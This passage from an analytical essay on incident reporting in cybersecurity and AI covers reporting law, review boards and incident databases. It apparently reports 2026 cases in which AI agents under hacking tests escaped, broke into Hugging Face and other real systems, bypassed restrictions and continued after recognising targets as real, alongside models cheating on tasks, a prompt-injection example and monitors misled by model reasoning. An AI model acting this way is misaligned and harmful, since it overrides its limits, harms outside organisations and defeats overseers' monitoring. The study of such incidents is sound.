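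Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or what causes it. They also did not test whether companies without a written report suffered more breaches later. The study is good evidence that legal advice stops companies from writing down some lessons, but not that it leads to more attacks.

They propose protecting everything a company produces while responding to an incident, whether or not a lawyer is involved. The company would keep this protection even if it shared the material with insurers, suppliers or regulators. In return, it would have to publish certain facts in a standard form, and claimants could use those facts. US aviation law makes a similar distinction. Claimants suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's accident report as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Choosing which facts companies must publish would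 be the hard part. Companies would probably want a short list, and anything left off it would become harder for claimants to obtain.

### Proposals to copy aviation

*That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity “Near Misses”* (Bair, Bellovin and colleagues, 2018) proposes a Cyber Safety Reporting System based on aviation's voluntary schemes. It would collect near misses because they reveal less about the company than actual incidents and, because they have no victims, give fewer people a reason to sue. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the article, says fear of lawsuits is the main reason the industry learns so little.

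The SolarWinds attack of 2020 shows what such a system might catch. Intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, which thousands of organisations used. One organisation's security product stopped them, and its staff traced the intrusion to the SolarWinds server but did not investigate in depth how the intruders had got there. If they had, and had told others, somebody might have discovered the campaign sooner. That is easier to see in hindsight, because large companies block suspicious activity all the time and cannot investigate every case.

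Aviation's incentive to report may also be hard to copy. The FAA can offer some protection to pilots who report to NASA because it is the agency that would otherwise penalise them. A breached company worries at least as much about lawsuits from its customers, which a regulator cannot promise to prevent.

Other researchers wanted an equivalent of the NTSB for cyber incidents. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) draws on a four-month workshop in 2021 with more than 70 experts, but the findings are the three organisers' own and, they say, do not represent a consensus. They point out that most cyber incidents leave no crash site, so a board would first have to find out that something had happened. They think it should then look for several contributing factors instead of a single root cause, and report when a security product failed to detect what its maker had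 promised it would. They say investigators rarely examine or report such failures.

Participants disagreed about standard reporting forms. A form with fixed categories makes it easier to count trends, but it limits the questions that researchers can ask later. This is a bigger problem when attackers change their methods, because a new kind of attack may not fit any category. *Learning from safety science* (Ebert et al., 2023) similarly argues that investigators who look for a technical cause tend to find one and recommend a technical fix, while those who look at the organisation's culture may blame that for the same incident.

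### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government set up a board of this kind under a 2021 executive order, and its first members took their seats in February 2022. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, describes its work and its end. The board completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software; the Lapsus$ hacking group; and an intrusion into Microsoft's email service that exposed senior US officials' messages. In the third review, in April 2024, the board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft, which shows that it was willing to criticise a powerful company that was also the victim of an attack.

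It had much less power than the NTSB. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and only the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA could assign it a case. Critics also worried that some of its members worked for technology companies that might compete with a company under review. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, warned in 2025 that there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest".

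By then the board had no members. The Department of Homeland Security had dismissed them in January 2025, describing the move as a way to cut costs. The dismissals ended the board's review of Salt Typhoon, the Chinese-linked hacking of American telephone networks, before it was finished.

The gap became obvious in November 2026, when several large systems failed within six days. Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide for most of a day, and the FAA stopped departures at every US airport. JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency also had outages. Officials have not linked any of the failures to hackers. Microsoft blamed a defect in a fix it had installed in July, combined with heavy traffic and missing capacity. The FAA's initial investigation points to two sites that flooded its network with data. One of the sites was getting a new router.

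Senator Mark Warner suspects that organisations are rushing to patch vulnerabilities that AI is exposing. If he is right, defending against attacks has caused accidents, as in the pipeline example, but no one independent has checked this. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) calls the organisations' own explanations self-serving, though perhaps accurate.

The board could have investigated an accidental outage, because its charter defined a significant incident by the harm it caused and did not require an attacker, but none of its three reviews concerned one. Members of Congress have proposed two successors. A bill introduced in the House on 17 November would create a board within CISA to investigate cyber and AI incidents. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's bill, which would create an independent board. Hanson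 reports that this board would have subpoena power. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### American sharing law in late 2026

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, or ways to defend against one. It limits their liability for sharing, exempts the information from disclosure under public-records laws and preserves legal privilege. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* adds that the Act gives some protection from antitrust law and restricts how regulators can use what companies share.

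These protections lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived them that November and has since extended them for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) says the short extensions make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

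A second law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), makes some reporting compulsory, but its main duties have not yet begun. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to tell CISA about substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA published a proposed rule in 2024, and companies objected that it covered too many of them and would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), and it was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Meanwhile, CISA has expanded its voluntary reporting form to cover attackers' techniques in more detail.

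Schwarcz and colleagues doubt that either law solves the problem they found. Both preserve privilege when a company reports to certain parts of the federal government, but not when it shares the same analysis with its insurer, auditor or suppliers. Customers can still use the underlying information in a lawsuit about the breach. Both laws also depend on the company having a useful analysis, and a company whose lawyer asked for no report has little to share.

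### Europe's Part-IS rules

European aviation regulators have brought information security into the system they already use for safety. The European Union's Part-IS rules, which have applied in full since 22 February 2026, cover organisations such as airlines, large airports, aircraft manufacturers, maintenance companies and air traffic services. Each must run an information security management system focused on events that could affect aviation safety.

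An organisation must notify its aviation regulator of any incident or vulnerability that may pose a significant risk to safety, and send a report within 72 hours. If the problem affects an aircraft or its parts, it must also tell the company that holds the design approval. An organisation may have to report a vulnerability before anyone has exploited it, so the rules cover some near misses as well as attacks. The organisation's internal scheme for reporting security events may be part of its existing safety scheme.

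Suppose a European airline finds that a loadsheet omits 51 passengers. The omission is an ordinary safety matter if an employee typed the wrong code, but it is also an information security incident if an intruder changed the record. A joint scheme lets staff report the omission without first deciding what caused it, and lets safety and security specialists examine it together.

The two fields still differ under the joint scheme. Part-IS requires organisations to establish that people with access to important systems are trustworthy. This could discourage honest reporting, as similar checks could at chemical plants. The rules also exclude harm that does not affect flight safety, such as the theft of passengers' card details. They took effect too recently to tell whether organisations now report more or staff have become more guarded.

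### Do shared reports reduce attacks?

According to the best evidence, warnings get people to fix problems. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues then found operators whose systems were still vulnerable and warned a randomly chosen half of them. Just over a week later, 39.5% of the warned group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the others. But these warnings were specific and went directly to the people who could act on them. A general account of another organisation's breach would probably have less effect.

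Showing that sharing prevents attacks is harder. In 2006 Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that attacks spiked after a manufacturer patched a vulnerability that had not been public, then gradually declined. This fits the invented example, in which publication raises the risk for anyone slow to fix the problem. After American sharing protections lapsed in 2025, officials and experts could say only that the government may have received less information, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The lapse does not show whether sharing prevents attacks, because nobody has a complete count of attacks before and after it, and attackers could have changed their behaviour for other reasons.

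Woods and colleagues cite several studies that found the incident information organisations share is often of questionable value. They also cite an earlier workshop that concluded the IT industry lacks strong processes for extracting and publishing lessons. Weak results from existing schemes therefore do not prove that better reports would fail too.

An agency could repeat the Heartbleed experiment with different kinds of report. It could send some companies a bare warning and others a full account of how an attack succeeded, then check from outside a month later which companies had fixed the problem. This would show whether the extra detail, which attackers and claimants can also use, makes defenders more likely to act, though it would not measure how many attacks were prevented.

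## Do AI incident rules separate accidents from deliberate harm?

Most AI incident rules do not separate accidents from deliberate harm. Lawmakers have mostly defined reportable AI incidents by the harm they cause, so a company can usually report one before it knows whether somebody caused it on purpose, just as an airline can report a corrupted loadsheet under Europe's Part-IS rules. Companies therefore don't have to guess at intent within a few days, but many attacks and malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone go unreported. People who work on AI also disagree about what "safety" and "security" mean, which adds to the difficulty.

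### Two ways to divide safety from security

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes AI safety from AI security mainly by what each protects. Safety protects the outside world from the system, for example by stopping a self-driving car from hitting a pedestrian, while security protects the system from malicious outsiders, such as someone trying to extract its training data. Researchers in the two fields had worked somewhat separately. For example, a US government funding programme for safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on defending them against adversaries.

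Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead divide the two fields by intent, as engineers in older industries often do. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so that the recipient notices if noise has changed a letter. But an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect the change. Lin and colleagues argue that calling both problems "AI safety" hides that they need different tools. They cite the *International AI Safety Report*, which counts protection against malicious use as part of safety.

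*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) returns to the division by what is protected, and adds that reports on security incidents need more information about the attacker.

Misuse of a working model does not fit neatly into either scheme. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to write convincing letters from a bank, and it does. By Lin and colleagues' definitions, this is not a safety failure, because somebody intended the harm, nor a security failure, because nobody attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. They place misuse where the two fields overlap, but neither of their examples matches this case. One is a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, and the other is an attacker who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its filters. Under Qi and colleagues' scheme, the letters are a safety problem because they harm outsiders, even though the person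 causing the harm is an adversary and the bank's customers would call it an attack.

Whether an incident is labelled an accident or misuse can affect who pays for the harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American court could hold a company liable if its model had no safeguards and caused harm, but might not if the company had followed best practice and a user got round the safeguards. A company therefore has a reason to describe a harmful event as misuse, much as the water service at Maroochy Shire had a reason to blame a hacker.

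### What companies must report

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A separate article covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how their developers can comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published a non-binding common framework for reports.

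*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares most of these rules. The Code of Practice deadlines come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the RAISE Act deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office if the provider also developed the underlying model | Not covered |
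| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | AI Office | Only as background to a serious incident |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Only some deception by a model |
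| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | A state office | Same as California |
| OECD framework | Harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | None | Each government decides | Classed separately, as "hazards" |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law, SB 315, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

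Article 73 applies whether or not anyone meant to cause harm. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists examples from the draft guidance, such as misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Any of these could be an accident or the work of an attacker. The main gap is that Article 73 requires a report only when harm results. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, a company does not have to report that somebody has taken control of its AI system unless this leads to one of the harms listed in the Act.

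The Code of Practice comes closest to treating attacks separately, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. These include theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. California requires developers to report the same theft only if it results in death or injury. That harm could come months after the theft, when a report would be too late to help the victim.

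AI incident rules protect confidentiality and the people who report less fully than aviation rules do. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. It also protects employees who manage critical safety risks from retaliation if they report certain dangers or violations. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. These protections mainly help employees who believe their company is doing something wrong. An engineer who reports having misconfigured a test does not get the protection that a mechanic in aviation gets for reporting a mistake.

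### The four triggers in California

Only one of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly describes an attack.

| Critical safety incident | Accident or attack? | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or removes model weights without authorisation | Usually an attack | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Either | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
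| The developer loses control of a model | Usually an accident to the developer, though an attacker could cause it | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Neither fits well | None, but the event must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, can involve deliberate harm or an accident. The definition covers a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, where a person intends the harm. It also covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, where perhaps nobody does.

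Deception is the only one of the four that a company must report before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition to the best-known laboratory incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. To be reportable, the event had to meet three conditions:

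- The models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get round its controls or monitoring. They bypassed restrictions, but the public accounts do not say whether they tried to hide this.
- It happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour. The test was meant to measure hacking skills, but not on a real company, so this condition was arguably met.
- It demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to show, because nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited.

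They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. They also object that companies often cannot tell whether these conditions are met without the kind of investigation a report is supposed to prompt. Older industries often set a lower threshold for reporting. Air accident investigators must alert the security authorities if they merely suspect sabotage, and American ports must report a cyber incident that "could reasonably lead to" serious disruption.

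There is a reason to have a threshold, though. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable, California's emergency office would receive many reports of models taking shortcuts in programming exercises. But the current definition is so narrow that a break-in at another company may not qualify.

### Europe's new dates, and the first reports

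The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postpones the main requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and Pustozerova and colleagues write that it still applies from 2 August 2026.

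Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists section 1 of the Act's third chapter, which contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, among the postponed parts. A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system, and so nothing to report under Article 73, until December 2027. A regulator might disagree, but few companies are likely to volunteer reports while the question is unsettled.

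Developers of general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Omnibus did not postpone this duty, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that it had not filed formal reports on two other events, one involving a German website and the other RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before developers have to report it.

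The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, discussing the German website on 7 September, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. This was probably the Hugging Face report, since Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the website case.

Developers may also have a legal argument for not reporting. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

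*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The Commission's question about the number of incidents suggests that formal reports had not given it a full picture. The public knows even less about filings in California, because they are confidential. The state's first summary, with companies' names removed, is due in 2027.

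### How databases record intent

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents from news stories and other public sources, and some record whether the harm was deliberate. The AI Incident Tracker, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), labels each incident by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the incident happened before or after the system's release. An outcome counts as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal.

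This works well for a criminal who clones a voice to steal money (human, intentional) or a coding assistant that wrongly deletes a customer's database (AI, probably unintentional). An AI agent that breaks into a server to find the answers to a test is harder to classify. The break-in was a means to the agent's goal, so someone classifying the incident could call it intentional. The developer did not intend it, and the server's owner would call it an attack. The database has only one field for intent, so it cannot record all three views. It would need to specify whose intent the field describes.

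Other databases let coders record more doubt. The AI Incident Database, which supplies the MIT tracker's records, hosts several classification schemes because its editors expect reasonable people to classify the same event differently. One scheme lets coders mark a technical cause as "known" or only "potential". But Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

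*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of 487 records about AI agents. It separates 110 attacks or attempted attacks from 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered. The other 285 records are vulnerabilities and research demonstrations, only five of which led to real harm. Safety failures therefore make up about 46% of the 202 attacks and failures. The registry contains only events that somebody made public and its compilers found, so this share does not estimate how often agents fail by accident. The choice of sources also affects the figures. In one part of the registry, leaving out a single website that had supplied many records raised the share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

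The catalogue is still a useful check on how developers test agents. InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 test cases, consists entirely of attacks, so a company that relied on it would learn nothing about how its agent behaves when no one is attacking it.

There is little evidence on whether the labels are reliable. A second person checked all of the registry's records but could see the first person's labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly did not publish a measure of agreement. A better test would have two people label the same records independently. Suppose they agree on 170 of 200 events (85%), and each calls 160 (80%) unintentional. Random labelling in those proportions would produce 68% agreement (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that gives (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68)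 = 0.53, which many researchers would call moderate.

Even if labelers agreed on every incident, their labels could still be wrong. Two people who read the early news stories about the Oldsmar water plant would both have recorded an attack. So databases need to revisit labels when new evidence appears, and leave intent blank when the source does not establish it. The Agent Incident Registry already leaves fields blank when its sources do not support an answer.

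### What a report should contain

Public databases also lack the evidence needed to settle many disputes about cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that developers rarely publish an agent's written reasoning or browsing history, which may contain private information. They propose looking for three kinds of cause: how developers built the system, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how it understood or carried out the task.

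One event can involve an attack, a developer's failure and an AI agent's error. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to email a customer's address to a stranger, and follows it. An attacker wrote the instruction, which makes this a *prompt injection*. But the developer may also have failed to filter suspicious text, and the agent mistook part of a web page for an instruction it should follow. If the person filing the report records only the attack, other developers may not learn that better filtering could have stopped it.

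Pustozerova and colleagues want separate fields for attacks on agents. They gathered comments from 23 experts and drew up a list of what to record, including:

- the messages the agent exchanged and the reasoning it wrote down
- what it read from or wrote to its memory
- where its outside data came from
- which tools it could use, and which it did use
- how independently it was meant to act, and how independently it acted
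- who gave it the task, and whose permissions it was using.

These details could help investigators tell an attack from an accident. In the email example, the record of outside data would show where the instruction came from, and the record of permissions would show whether the agent had used the customer's own account. The list is preliminary, and nobody has tested whether companies can collect all these details or whether they help investigators reach the right answer.

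Companies also have to keep the evidence long enough. The AI Act requires them to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. If an attacker plants a false instruction in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in September, the log of the original change may already have been deleted.

Initial reports do not need all this detail. The European Commission's template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves firm conclusions for a final report. The OECD framework covers specific causes earlier, such as human error and intentional misuse. Fixed categories make reports easier to compare, but staff who have to choose one within two days will often be wrong, as the engineers at Petro Rabigh were. A form could include "unknown" as an option and require the company to update its answer later.

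### Who should receive reports, and what they could do with them

Wei and Heim draw on nine case studies from safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). They list the main design choices as the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether harm must have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens afterwards. These choices affect one another. A regulator that can fine companies is well placed to enforce a compulsory system, but staff may be more candid with an agency that has no such power, such as NASA in aviation. A system meant to catch attackers needs names and technical evidence, while one meant to learn about honest mistakes may get more reports if people can stay anonymous.

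One proposal is to follow aviation more closely by separating safety reports from decisions about liability and having independent investigators examine the worst events. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's aviation reporting rules as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with just culture, and suggest a similar approach for Article 73. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because aviation's rules mainly protect individual employees, whereas an AI incident report normally comes from the company that chose the safeguards. Protecting an engineer who admits a mistake is easier to justify than protecting a company that saved money by not testing its model. A law could protect the engineer and still let regulators and victims use the facts against the company.

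An independent investigator would also need access to computers that the developer or its suppliers control, because most of the evidence about an AI incident is on them. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers, because authorities often will not know which questions to ask until after an incident. They would also require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody has been hurt.

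Companies can object that wider reporting would be expensive and overwhelm regulators with trivial incidents. Suppose a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day, and one task in a million involves an attempt to get round a control. That developer alone would file ten reports a day, or 3,650 a year. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reporting for less urgent events, and a short initial notice where a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. The developer could send quarterly totals for attempts that its controls blocked, and individual reports for those that affected someone else's systems.

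Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessments uncover, it can avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments. To address this, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments. The medical device rules had a similar weakness, because their deadlines began only when a company learned of a vulnerability.

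Attackers could also exploit the reporting system. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows what a report must contain could design an attack that the required records would not reveal. An attacker could also cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information. Publishing only totals helps protect that information, but not always. Suppose a regulator publishes a figure only when at least five companies have reported an incident. A competitor could file false reports from four fake companies, and if the figure were then published, it would know that its one real rival had also reported. The regulator would therefore have to check who is reporting, which is harder if it has promised them anonymity.

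## What did the AI laboratory incidents of 2026 show about reporting?

California's law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in still became one of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside team all published accounts. It also led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records, where it eventually found four incidents it had missed. In each case, AI agents reached real organisations' systems over the internet during tests of their hacking skills. Neither company intended this, but the organisations still suffered intrusions.

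### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, and the wording of Hugging Face's announcement comes from Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
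| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a shared software service fails, responders find that someone has taken control of it. OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent, running on an unknown model, has attacked it |
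| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits this publicly |

On 19 and 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI were investigating the same event without knowing it. Hugging Face was looking for an attacker, and OpenAI was looking into odd behaviour in a test. They made the connection when OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among its agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins.

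OpenAI was partly lucky to find out about the attack on Hugging Face when it did, because the alert on 19 July concerned activity that OpenAI describes as separate. It might otherwise have heard from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's admission was quick, but it is not a clear example of voluntary reporting, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI.

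Hugging Face later accepted that the agents had not set out to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The company still had to deal with stolen credentials and copied code, as it would have after any other intrusion.

### Why the early warnings did not stop the tests

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's explanation for the missed warning in May. One team had seen the agents' message board, but the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the July security response.

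The technical report makes this harder to understand. The staff who handled the alert on 27 June had also noticed the message board, so at least two groups knew of it before 5 July. OpenAI does not say why the information failed to reach the people in charge, or whether anyone tried to pass it on in May. The company's two documents, published on the same day, differ slightly on how serious the failure was. The technical report concludes that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the shorter post says they "should have".

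People may have kept quiet because nobody was sure who should deal with the incidents. Neither document suggests that they feared punishment. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising such behaviour can take several kinds of specialist. A researcher who sees a model cheat on a task may consider it a familiar training problem, because models often cheat. A security engineer who finds a compromised server looks for the weakness that let someone in. The European chemical sites had a similar division between process engineers and IT staff.

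OpenAI was much better at reporting the software flaw. It privately told the software's maker on 6 July, the day after it opened the security incident. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is an established practice, so staff knew what to send and to whom. They seem to have had no equally clear route for reporting that a model was behaving strangely.

The July response would have been reasonable for an ordinary fault. OpenAI closed the known gaps, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted the tests. It also did better than the refinery in the Triton case by preserving the failed service's storage. But the agents still had a reason to look for another way out, and by 8 July they were back on the internet. OpenAI had responded as if failures do not adapt to defences, but this one came from software it was testing for its ability to get past them.

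For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof, much as the Thirlwall Inquiry wanted hospitals to do when they suspect deliberate harm.

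This rule might not have stopped the test on 27 June. The responders found that the alert reflected real activity and traced it to an authorised test, which probably made it seem less worrying. If "it's only our test" counts as a sufficient explanation, responders could make the same decision again. The rule would work better if it also required them to check whether the activity was within the test's limits.

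OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the company already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring, so it is harder to know how well the system would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

### How Anthropic found its incidents

Anthropic started its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The company had identified three incidents by 24 July. It tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July, reached two, and published its account on 30 July.

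The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and none of the victims had noticed. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so staff who read a few hundred records at random would almost certainly have missed them all.

The tests ran in an environment built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had checked carefully enough to find out.

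The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered it in August while gathering records to share with the evaluator METR. The outside review was therefore useful before it began, because preparing for it led the company to examine records that its own search had left out.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, but it could still have missed some. A search that misses three incidents in ten has about a 24% chance of finding all four known ones (0.7⁴), even if it wasn't designed with those four in mind. The search also does not rule out less serious incidents.

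### Who should judge the cause?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to *misalignment*, meaning model behaviour that developers do not want. The models had been misinformed about the internet, and their written reasoning mostly described the real systems as part of the simulation. Claude Opus 4.7, however, identified its target as real but continued.

Anthropic added that, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In practice, this mainly spared Irregular, the evaluation partner, from blame. This was sensible, because Anthropic needed Irregular's help and a contractor that expects blame may be slower to hand over its logs. But the victims had not agreed to a blameless review and could reasonably want to know which company had failed to check the connection.

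Anthropic later revised its judgement. Its researchers restarted the model involved in the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the incident's record with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

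The first review had, in effect, trusted the model's written reasoning as a blameless review trusts an engineer's account. Investigators need to check a model's account against other evidence, whether or not a model can be at fault. Software can make the same mistake as the first review. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident by relying on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

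Both explanations are partly right. A properly closed test environment would have prevented all four incidents, and a more careful model would have done less harm in an open one. But the explanations lead to different remedies. A company can repair a test environment in weeks, whereas a misaligned model may need more training or a delayed release. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the operational explanation, though managers who skipped a basic check might prefer to blame the model.

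The developer has to make the first judgement, because it must decide within hours or days what to switch off. It should label that judgement as provisional, as Anthropic did when it promised to update its July account. The final judgement would be more credible from people who have full access to the evidence and nothing to gain from the answer. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a conclusion that made its models look worse, although it knew METR would examine the same records.

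### What the outside reviewers could examine

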